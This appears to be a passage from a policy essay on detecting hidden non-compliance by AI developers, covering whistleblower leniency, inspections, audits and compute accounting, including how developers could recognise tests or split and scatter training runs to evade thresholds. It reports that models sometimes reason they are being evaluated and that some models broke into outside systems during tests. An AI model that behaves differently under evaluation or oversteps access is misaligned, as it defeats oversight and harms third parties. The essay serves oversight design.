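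So confessing is the safer choice for a manager who sees at least about a 17% chance that the other will confess. The other manager can make the same calculation, which gives both more reason for suspicion. A secret is even harder to keep when many people share it. If ten people are involved and each has a 3% chance of confessing, any one of them faces a 24% chance (1 − 0.97⁹) that at least one of the other nine will confess first. The offer has to be limited to the first confessor, or everyone could safely wait to see whether an investigation began.

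The effect of leniency is hard to measure because nobody can count undetected cartels. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller estimated it from changes in the number of cartels discovered. Miller reasoned that if leniency exposes cartels, discoveries should jump soon after it starts, and that if it also discourages new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level. American cartel cases from 1985 to 2005 followed this pattern after the 1993 reform. Miller's model implied that the rate at which cartels formed had fallen by roughly 60% and that the detection rate had risen by about as much.

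A later fall in discoveries could also mean that the surviving cartels had become better at hiding, so the estimate of deterrence depends on the model. Steffen Brenner's 2009 study of the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme found that it sped up investigations, but did not find clear evidence that it deterred cartels. This may be because the European scheme was less generous and less predictable than the American one at the time.

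Laboratory experiments support the idea that leniency deters cartels by making their members distrust each other. In *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), Maria Bigoni and colleagues had students play companies that could form cartels. When the first to report got immunity, a high fine deterred cartels even if the chance of an outside investigation was zero. In an earlier experiment by the same group, leniency reduced the number of cartels but made the remaining ones more stable. When the experimenters also paid participants to report, they routinely reported cartels and prices fell.

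The approach would need some adapting for AI. Members of a cartel are rivals who would happily see one another fined, while the staff of a developer are colleagues and often friends. More importantly, SB 53 fines only the company. An engineer who helped to hide an incident faces no penalty under the Act, so the state has nothing to forgive. Leniency for individuals becomes useful once a law makes individuals liable, for example for a false certificate like those discussed earlier. It would be more immediately useful when a secret involves several companies, such as a developer, the auditor that approved its tests and the cloud provider that ran them. (A discount for a single company that reports its own breach rests on a different calculation.)

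In the earlier experiment, excluding ringleaders from leniency did not change how many cartels formed, but the cartels charged higher prices. Exclusion also makes the ringleader the one person everyone else can safely trust not to report them. Legislators are often tempted to exclude ringleaders anyway, because letting a guilty person off is unattractive.

### False tips, leaked secrets and internal reporting

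Companies worry that rewards will encourage people to invent breaches. The worry has some basis, since at least a third of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had a grudge. Beri and Baker reply that a false tip does little harm unless it succeeds. If officials often punished companies because of false tips, companies would expect a fine whether or not they complied, and would have less reason to comply. If officials check each tip against records, a false one mainly wastes their time. The SEC also pays whistleblowers only from penalties it has collected, so people who invent breaches earn nothing. These safeguards protect companies well against undeserved fines but less well against damage to their reputations, so an office should keep tips confidential until it has confirmed them.

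Leaks are a more serious problem for AI than for most industries. A researcher who copies files to prove a violation could expose a security flaw or details that help a competitor, and one who took the model itself would create a worse danger than most violations do. The usual response is to protect reports to officials but not to the press. Federal trade-secrets law already gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to the government solely to report a suspected violation of law. Officials can also ask the whistleblower where a file is and then demand it from the company.

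But if officials ignore a report, the whistleblower has no other protected channel. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects going to the press, as the unnamed OpenAI employees did when they told Reuters about the German wiki. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when an official report has failed, when reporting would be futile or when the danger is serious and imminent, but never for classified information. The exception for failed reports seems right, because the whistleblower can prove the failure with a dated receipt. The exception for futility would invite people to skip the regulator, because whether reporting would be futile is a matter of opinion.

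Employers also fear that staff who can earn a reward from the state will stop telling their managers about problems that the company could fix quickly. The evidence is fairly reassuring. In the pharmaceutical study by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), which Beri and Baker cite, 18 of the 22 insiders had tried to fix the problem internally before suing, even though a lawsuit could make them rich. The SEC also lets people report internally first without losing their priority over later informants. If they come to the SEC within 120 days, it treats their information as having arrived on the day they told the company.

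An AI office could copy that rule, but it should not require people to report internally first. An internal report gets the problem fixed in an honest company, but if managers are hiding the problem, they learn from the report that someone has noticed and have time to alter the logs before an inspector asks for them.

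## Inspecting models, records and staff

An inspection has to start by protecting the evidence, because a warning gives managers time to alter records. The inspector can then request records, question staff, test the model, compare these sources and decide what to infer from anything the company withholds. European officials have strong new powers to test models, but weak powers for the other steps.

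### Preserving evidence

In August 2015, American regulators were pressing Volkswagen to explain why its diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. According to the statement of facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, an in-house lawyer then hinted to engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming, and about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of files. Investigators later recovered many of them.

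A preservation order should arrive without warning and take effect at once. For an AI developer, it should cover test logs, alerts, staff chats and saved copies of models. If staff retrain a model and discard the old version, inspectors can no longer test that version. The inspector can send the same order to cloud providers and outside testers, who may hold copies. AI agents can produce enormous logs, and storing all of them would be expensive, so the order should specify the systems and dates it covers.

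Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission can order a company to keep documents. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep its internal documents about the chatbot Grok until the end of the year. The AI Act's rules on evaluating models include no such power, either in the Act's own provision (European Commission, *Article 92*) or in the detailed procedure (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, 2026).

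### Requesting records

An inspector who asks for "evidence of testing" will probably receive the tests that make the company look best. It is safer to ask first for complete lists of model versions, test runs, alerts and exceptions, then pick items from them and demand the original files with their saved edit history. The inspector can also check whether the company is leaving records out by requesting a broad category that includes a few the inspector already has, perhaps from a whistleblower or another company, and seeing whether those appear in the reply.

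No inspector can read everything, but a random sample can be enough to find widespread falsification. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *n* randomly chosen records are all genuine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, the inspector needs to get that figure down to 5%, so

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

If 1% of the records are false, the inspector needs to read 299. If 0.1% are false, the number rises to 2,995. At fifteen minutes a record, the first sample takes about two working weeks and the second almost nineteen.

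These figures assume that the inspector always recognises a false record. If forgeries fool the inspector half the time, the required sample rises from 299 to 598. A good guess about where to look can make the sample much smaller. Suppose 1,000 of a million records are false, and all of them are among the 20,000 that staff created in the week before a release. Then 5% of that week's records are false, and a sample of 59 of them is enough.

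Random sampling is a poor way to find a single crucial record. If a company had falsified one of 141,006 runs, the number in Anthropic's review of its own tests, an inspector would have to examine 133,956 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. A tip or an alert from another company is a better way to find one bad incident.

Sampling covers only records on the list that the company supplied. If staff never declared a test or a model, the sample cannot include it, however many records the inspector reads. The inspector therefore needs to check the list against a source the company doesn't control, or against numbering that would show a gap.

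### Questioning staff

The inspector should interview several people who took part in the same decision, separately and on the same day so that they cannot compare accounts overnight. It helps to get each person's account before showing them any documents, since people tend to fit their memories to what they read. A company lawyer who sits in represents the company and can report back on what each employee said, so staff with something awkward to say should be able to bring their own lawyer.

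A conversation of this kind helped to end Volkswagen's deception. The company had given Californian officials technical excuses for more than a year. On 19 August 2015, according to the statement of facts, an employee disobeyed supervisors and told the officials that the cars treated their exhaust differently in the laboratory. Volkswagen formally admitted this two weeks later.

Under EU competition law, European Commission inspectors can arrive unannounced at a company's offices, copy files, seal rooms and ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents. The Commission can fine a company that obstructs an inspection. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because, during an inspection, a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The Digital Services Act gives the Commission similar powers. Under both laws, staff have to answer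 questions only during an inspection, and the Commission needs a person's consent to interview them formally at any other time.

The AI Act's rules on evaluating models, set out in Article 92 and the implementing regulation, cover access to the model but do not mention entering offices or questioning employees. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), said that the Commission "reserves the right to interview AI company staff during investigations", but did not identify a legal basis. Officials can invite employees to talk, but an engineer who declines does not breach Article 92 or the implementing regulation.

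The AI Act may offer a way round this. As adopted in 2024, it also gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Under EU product law, those powers include unannounced site visits. But they are meant for checking products on the market, and a developer would surely contest the AI Office using them to search a research laboratory for an unreleased model.

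California's general law on investigations lets the Attorney General subpoena documents and witnesses. The Attorney General can therefore compel an engineer to testify, but has no power under SB 53 to demand access to the model the engineer worked on.

### Testing without giving the game away

Volkswagen's cars passed their official tests because their software detected when they were being tested. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, it monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory, the wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel stays still. When the software detected that pattern, it ran the emission controls fully. At other times it cut them back, so on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

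Repeating the official test more often or more carefully would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University instead put portable equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly complied. Californian officials then ran tests that varied from the standard routine. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and confessed only when regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 models without an explanation.

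Knowing when a test will happen can be as useful to a polluter as knowing what it involves. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou studied American air-quality monitors that took a reading once every six days, on a schedule the government published in advance. He used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to check the air on the other five days. Particle pollution was about 1.6% higher when the monitors were off, and the gap was wider when an area was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some of them helped to organise the temporary improvement.

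The 1.6% gap is small, and satellite data can't show which factory or official was responsible. But the evidence that the schedule caused the gap is strong, because nothing in the weather or the working week follows a six-day cycle.

Random timing removes this advantage without adding any visits. Suppose a developer switches off a safeguard for ten days. If inspectors come every sixth day, the developer can switch it back on for their visits, and they will never catch it. If the inspectors instead roll a die each morning and visit only on a six, they make the same number of visits on average, but the chance of at least one visit during those ten days is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or 84%.

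An AI developer has more ways to recognise a test than Volkswagen had. It can read the questions as they arrive, see which account sent them and switch that account to a more cautious version of the model. It could also train the model on any questions it expects to see again. The model may also detect a test by itself, since the written reasoning of advanced models sometimes includes statements that they are probably being evaluated.

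Under EU rules, the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and the computers that host it. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as is necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

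The power to have logging switched off is the most valuable of these against a developer that wants to cheat, but officials don't have it for most products. Even where they have it, they depend on the developer to switch the logging off and to give them the right model. To check the model, they can compare its answers with those they get through customer accounts opened without identifying themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more formal check that uses statistical signatures to confirm that the model auditors tested is the one customers use. It also describes secure computing environments in which neither side can see the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, though only on small systems not in public use.

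Switching off logs also reduces safety. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in partly because its monitoring was running. Evaluators who test a model for hacking ability with the developer's logging off will need to keep their own complete logs.

The Commission can't keep an evaluation secret from the developer. It must first consult a board of national representatives, and it may evaluate a model only if information requests have been insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. Its request for access must give the purpose, the reasons and a deadline. The developer will therefore know roughly what officials are worried about and when they are coming, but officials can still withhold the questions they will ask.

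### Comparing sources and judging refusals

Models, records and staff each provide evidence of what happened, and an inspector learns most where that evidence conflicts. Suppose a release form dated Monday records that a model has passed its safety tests. The test server's log shows that the last test finished on Wednesday, and the engineer who ran it remembers hearing on Monday that the launch was going ahead anyway. Any of these could be a mistake, but together they suggest that somebody signed the form before the results existed, and the inspector can question whoever signed it.

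If the log is missing, the inspector has to decide what to conclude. An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. The jury was free to draw one about Google's deleted chats. American trade officials use a similar rule when they investigate unfairly cheap imports. If a foreign company withholds figures or blocks an inspection, the officials may choose the available facts that are least favourable to it. Without such a rule, a company with something to hide would do better to refuse to hand over evidence.

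The AI Act gives the Commission no general power of this kind, though it can fine a developer that denies access to a model or answers an information request misleadingly. The implementing regulation contains one small example, which lets the Commission treat a document as not confidential if a company claims that it is but does not justify the claim when asked.

An inference should be no broader than the gap in the evidence. If the log of one biology test is missing, that is a reason to presume that the model failed the test or that the company never ran it, but not that the company faked every other result. An inference is also fairer when the company had a duty to keep the record. A refusal to talk should be treated more carefully than a refusal to produce files. European courts have long held that the European Commission may demand facts and documents from a company but cannot force it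 to admit a breach. Individuals may also have a right to silence if they could face punishment.

### The 2026 inquiries

Before its formal powers took effect in August, the AI Office relied on voluntary talks with developers about how they complied, which the European Commission described as its "first tool of choice". CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reported that officials expected these talks to intensify after August, and to use the formal powers when talks were not enough.

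The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that officials asked developers how they protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

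The Commission did not name the developers it had asked about security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said it had left some out because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Leaving them out saves time, but it is a poor way to find hidden non-compliance, because a developer that is hiding something has every reason to appear cooperative in meetings. Sending every developer the same basic questions would be fairer and would put more answers on file to compare later.

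The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic arose from the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had got into three outside organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the inquiries on 14 October. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but according to Constantin's summary of the report, the office judged these insufficient and sent both companies information requests. Five days before the Euronews report, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the Commission's page on the panel.

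Bloomberg then reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc's account of the report, officials also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Neither company immediately replied to Bloomberg's request for comment.

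Opening proceedings is a step towards a fine and gives officials no new way to collect evidence. The implementing regulation lets the Commission use its investigative powers before opening proceedings. In urgent cases it can even take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage. The spokesperson said the Commission had not yet used its power to test a model in either case. The break-ins involved tests, and whether the AI Act covers such tests is disputed. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

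Google said in September that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The reports about planned proceedings mention only OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the United States, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. They told it to preserve every relevant document, protect employees who report wrongdoing from retaliation, and stop the testing until it could show that the tests were safe. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* summarises their allegations that OpenAI released an experimental model without adequate safeguards and may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has described the model as an internal prototype, not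 a release.

The attorneys general of California and New York did not sign. The letter can't force OpenAI to stop testing or hand over documents, but its demand to preserve them has some legal weight. After reading it, OpenAI could hardly claim that it did not expect a lawsuit, so destroying relevant records would risk the sort of trouble Google had in court.

The Commission must impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or of the day continuing conduct stopped, regardless of when it discovers the breach. A developer that broke the rules for a few months and then kept this secret for five years would therefore be safe from a fine. Investigative steps such as information requests restart the period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

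### How many inspectors there are

The AI Office started enforcement with 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Associated Press reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people. Two months later, The New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

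Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain called the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The sampling calculation above suggests why, since one official would need nearly two years to read a large enough sample at each of five developers if 0.1% of records were false. Interviewing engineers and testing models would take more time.

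AI tools could do much of the reading. Officials would need to choose them carefully, because the best models come from the companies they inspect. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. When choosing them, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer, or with any other provider, over at least the previous twelve months. It can still appoint an expert who has had such a contract. This is probably realistic, since few people can evaluate frontier models and many of them have worked with the companies that make them.

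### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on why this independence matters comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and a colleague described a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 under the existing system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

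Under the existing system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the technicians took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by chance. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. Owners had apparently been paying for false reports partly because it was cheaper than cleaning up.

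The experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeated measurements. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI developer's safety practices, and an auditor judging those practices can be generous without writing down a false number. The choice of auditor probably matters more for AI, because a second auditor cannot repeat a measurement to show that the first was too generous.

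The White House accord calls for six companies to hire outside auditors, which seems similar to the system that failed in Gujarat. A government could improve this arrangement cheaply by collecting the audit fees in a fund, assigning the auditors itself and paying a second team to repeat some of their work.

### What each level of audit can detect

An independent auditor can still miss a lot if the company controls what they see. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale for how much confidence an audit justifies. Their cost figures are loose estimates from January 2026.

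| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Deception it can detect | Deception it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Answers from several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Only glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, and staff interviews | Cherry-picked test results, and practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Long-running concealment, undeclared training runs, sophisticated fraud |
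| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, process and decision, all relevant staff, and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, and large undeclared training runs if records of computing are good enough | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

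An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. A typical conclusion might be that three weeks of testing found no sign that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That is useful if the company is honest, but a dishonest company could pass by supplying a weakened model, then truthfully advertise that outsiders had audited it.

AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, read its logs and ask staff in different departments how decisions are really made. But they still assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them. A regulator that suspects hidden non-compliance has reason to doubt both assumptions, so it needs an audit at AAL-3 or above to learn much about whether the company is hiding anything.

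Brundage and colleagues nevertheless recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, because they judged AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought significant investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but called both dates uncertain. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits, though they are frank about how little the lower-level audits can prove.

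Audits at the lower levels are still useful. To deceive an AAL-2 auditor, a company has to forge consistent logs and find staff in several departments who will tell the same story, any of whom could become a whistleblower. Audits also find problems that a company is willing to fix. In 2026, outside researchers with deep access found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. But a government shouldn't accept a clean report at AAL-1 or AAL-2 as evidence that a developer has hidden nothing.

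Cost is a weak objection to the higher levels. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 1% of the revenue of a company that just met SB 53's $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share of the leading developers' revenue. The risk of leaks is a stronger objection, because an auditor who can see every model and message is an attractive target for spies and competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the company's premises, or giving each audit team access to only some of the information.

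Even an accurate audit can mislead if it covers the wrong systems. A developer usually has many models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than anything it sells. An auditor may establish that the best-known product is safe while a riskier system runs elsewhere in the company. At AAL-3, all of the company's activities are in scope by default, but auditors can examine a system only if they know it exists. They can rule out a large undeclared training run only with reliable records of how the company's computers were used.

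## Accounting for chips and training runs

Compute accounting means tracking the use of computing power to show that developers have declared every large training run. It is useful against a dishonest developer because others hold much of the evidence. A company that trains a frontier model has to buy thousands of specialised chips, then house, power and cool them. The chip maker records the sale, the electricity company meters the power, and the building is visible in satellite photographs.

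*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) argues that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, because chips are physical objects. They are also hard to make, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that only a handful of companies manufacture the most advanced ones. A regulator could therefore learn from a few suppliers how many chips a developer ought to have.

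The power supply is even harder to hide. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws up to 700 watts, and its server and cooling roughly double that. A data centre with 100,000 H100s therefore needs about 140 megawatts, as much power as a small city.

### The turbines in Memphis

Outsiders used physical evidence of this kind against xAI, which opened a large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and powered it partly with portable gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, counted 35 turbines at the site and alleged that xAI was running them without the required air permits. xAI had applied for permits for 15 turbines in January 2025, and the city's mayor said that only 15 were switched on. In April the group published aerial thermal images showing 33 turbines giving off heat.

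xAI replied that its temporary turbines complied with all applicable laws. County officials had taken the view that turbines could stay on a site for up to 364 days without a permit, while the group denied that any exemption covered machines of that size. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines.

The images were strong evidence that more than 15 turbines were running, and nobody needed xAI's cooperation to take them. But they couldn't show whether the law required a permit. Similarly, an inspector who can measure only a data centre's heat and electricity use can estimate how much computing it does but usually not the purpose, because a chip draws power whether it is training a secret model or answering customers' questions.

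### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's job into two tasks. The first is to check declared computing, which means confirming that the developer trained each model as it reported and that the model has the properties the developer claims. The second is to look for undeclared computing, either in a known data centre or in one the inspector doesn't know about.

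Looking for a hidden run in a known data centre is mostly bookkeeping. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of that speed. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

The inspector asks the developer to assign all of this computation to particular training runs, experiments and services for customers. If the developer can account for only 95%, about 1.6 × 10^25 operations are missing. A hidden run that used the missing 5% every quarter would take about 19 months to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

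Few developers would wait that long. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) puts a typical training run at about 100 days and assumes that nobody will want one to last more than about 18 months. A 5% gap might therefore be tolerable in California, but it would be far too large in Europe, where the threshold is 10^25 and the same hidden run would reach it in 58 days.

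The law should also limit the number of operations that a developer may leave unexplained, whatever its size, rather than allow a 5% tolerance, which would let larger developers leave more computing unexplained. A developer with a million chips could reach even the Californian threshold in 58 days with 5% of its computing.

This is difficult to measure accurately. If the inspector assumes that the chips ran at 40% of full speed but they ran at 42%, the developer has performed 5% more operations than the inspector thinks. That error alone is large enough to conceal the run in the example. Inspectors would need usage logs and a way to check that nobody had altered them.

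### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

Even a perfect account becomes less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. If so, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. After those two years, the hidden run that needed 19 months could produce an equally capable model in about nine weeks.

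The legal effect is worse, because the later run would stay well under 10^26 operations and the developer wouldn't have to hide it from California. Legislators could cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep up, but the law would soon cover university groups and small companies. This is another reason to cover large developers based on their spending as well as the size of their models.

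### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues describe six ways, which they call layers, to verify how a developer uses its chips. They designed the layers for treaties between rival states and for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Each layer, if fully built, could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
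| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | The most detailed view of what chips did | Unsolved security problems; some existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
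| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total computing, while secure computers check samples of declared work | Can work with existing chips | Probably needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Almost ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Simple, with many precedents | Accomplices may lie well |
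| Intelligence agencies | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Needs no cooperation | Hard for anyone else to check |

The sensor layer is the closest to ordinary accounting. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector can choose two consecutive copies at random and repeat the training between them on a trusted computer, using the data and code the developer says it used. If the result doesn't match the later copy, the developer's account of the run is wrong. A trusted cluster with 1% as many chips as the developer used could repeat 1% of the work in the time the full run took. Power meters show roughly how much power the whole data centre used, and the inspector can check whether the declared work accounts for it.

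Several layers help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three layers has a 30% chance of missing a hidden run. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the same technician maintains the meters, the taps and the logs, and is helping to hide the run, that chance could be close to 30%.

Baker and colleagues write that people could probably get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and that many of the tools have not yet been built or stress-tested. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their forecast deliberately assumes that algorithms will improve quickly and that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites, but it still depends on governments paying for specialised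 monitoring equipment and for a data centre that both sides trust.

Monitoring could also do harm. A device that can read the traffic between a company's chips could help a spy steal the company's models, and a government could abuse detailed knowledge of what everyone is computing. Baker and colleagues recommend tools that keep the data confidential, and they would not monitor small-scale computing.

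A regulator can check a company in its own jurisdiction more easily than a state can verify a rival's compliance. If the law allows, the regulator can ask for invoices, electricity bills and usage logs without waiting for new chips. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a presidential order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. SB 53 has the same threshold, but it doesn't make developers account for the rest of their computing.

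### Splitting a run into pieces

A developer could try to stay below a threshold by splitting one training run into several smaller jobs, much as money launderers split a payment so that no bank has to report it. Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring" and argue that cloud providers, which rent out computers, could detect it.

Their method uses information that cloud providers mostly collect already, such as what hardware a customer booked, how long they booked it for, and how quickly data moved between the machines. A program flags a job as possible training if its total computing, its speed or its internal data traffic is above a set level. For total computing, that level might be a hundredth of the legal threshold, so that the program also catches parts of a larger run. The program then adds up each customer's flagged jobs if they run one after another, or if they run at the same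 time and exchange a lot of data. For example, twenty jobs of 6 × 10^24 operations add up to 1.2 × 10^26, so the provider would refer that customer for inspection.

Disguising the jobs doesn't help the customer much. The customer can add fake activity to make training look like a weather simulation, but can't remove the computing that training requires. The program will also flag some real weather simulations, which Seferis and Fist accept because few customers rent enough computing to need checking.

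The method assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, that they know who their customers really are, and that they share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator. Seferis and Fist say that providers currently do only some of this sharing. They argue for the method by reasoning through possible cases, and have not tried it on real cloud records.

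They identify one case in which it fails, when the parts of a training run hardly need to communicate with each other. They thought this unlikely at the frontier because the published experiments had involved models with at most a billion parameters, or weights. That argument is now weaker, since Rahman describes a 72-billion-parameter model, trained on scattered computers, that matched the quality of an ordinary model of about the same size from 2023.

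A more basic difficulty is that some developers own their data centres. Google, Meta and xAI run large ones, and any records from these would come from the company under suspicion. Detection by cloud providers is promising for developers that rent computers, but checking those that own them requires an outside inspector or tamper-resistant meters.

### Hiding the hardware itself

Rahman's study, published in May 2026, estimates what it would cost to train a large model on hardware scattered across many small sites. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Some assumptions in the study make hiding difficult. No site may have more computing power than 16 H100s, the registration limit in the strictest proposal Rahman found. The sites communicate over ordinary broadband, and the authorities are looking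 for them with satellite images, power records and inspections. Other assumptions favour the developer, which has up to two years and as much good training data as it needs.

Under these conditions, the hardware for a run equivalent to 10^25 operations, the European threshold, would cost about $31 million, and the hardware for 10^26, the Californian threshold, would cost $3.8 billion. The cost rises so steeply because scattered computers work together less efficiently as their number grows. By Rahman's estimate, an ordinary data centre could train a model as good as the one from the larger run with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth as many.

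These figures come from a simulation that goes well beyond existing experiments. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of California's threshold. Rahman considers it a robust finding that scattered training can cross the thresholds, but reports substantial uncertainty about the exact numbers above 10^26.

The number of sites probably matters more than the cost. The cheaper run needs 34 sites and the larger one about 4,700. Suppose each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being discovered during the run, perhaps because a landlord asks about the electricity bill. The authorities would then have about a 3% chance (1 − 0.999³⁴) of finding at least one site for the cheaper run, and about a 99% chance (1 − 0.999⁴⁷⁰⁰) for the larger one. As Rahman points out, finding a site doesn't prove what it was for, but it gives investigators somewhere to start.

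Rahman doubts that capping internet speeds or monitoring traffic would help much, and expects more from whistleblowers, financial investigation and a register of chips. A register is particularly effective against scattered training because such training needs more chips than ordinary training. Chips could also help confirm their own location. A trusted server would send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. If thousands of chips stopped replying at once, the authorities would know something was wrong.

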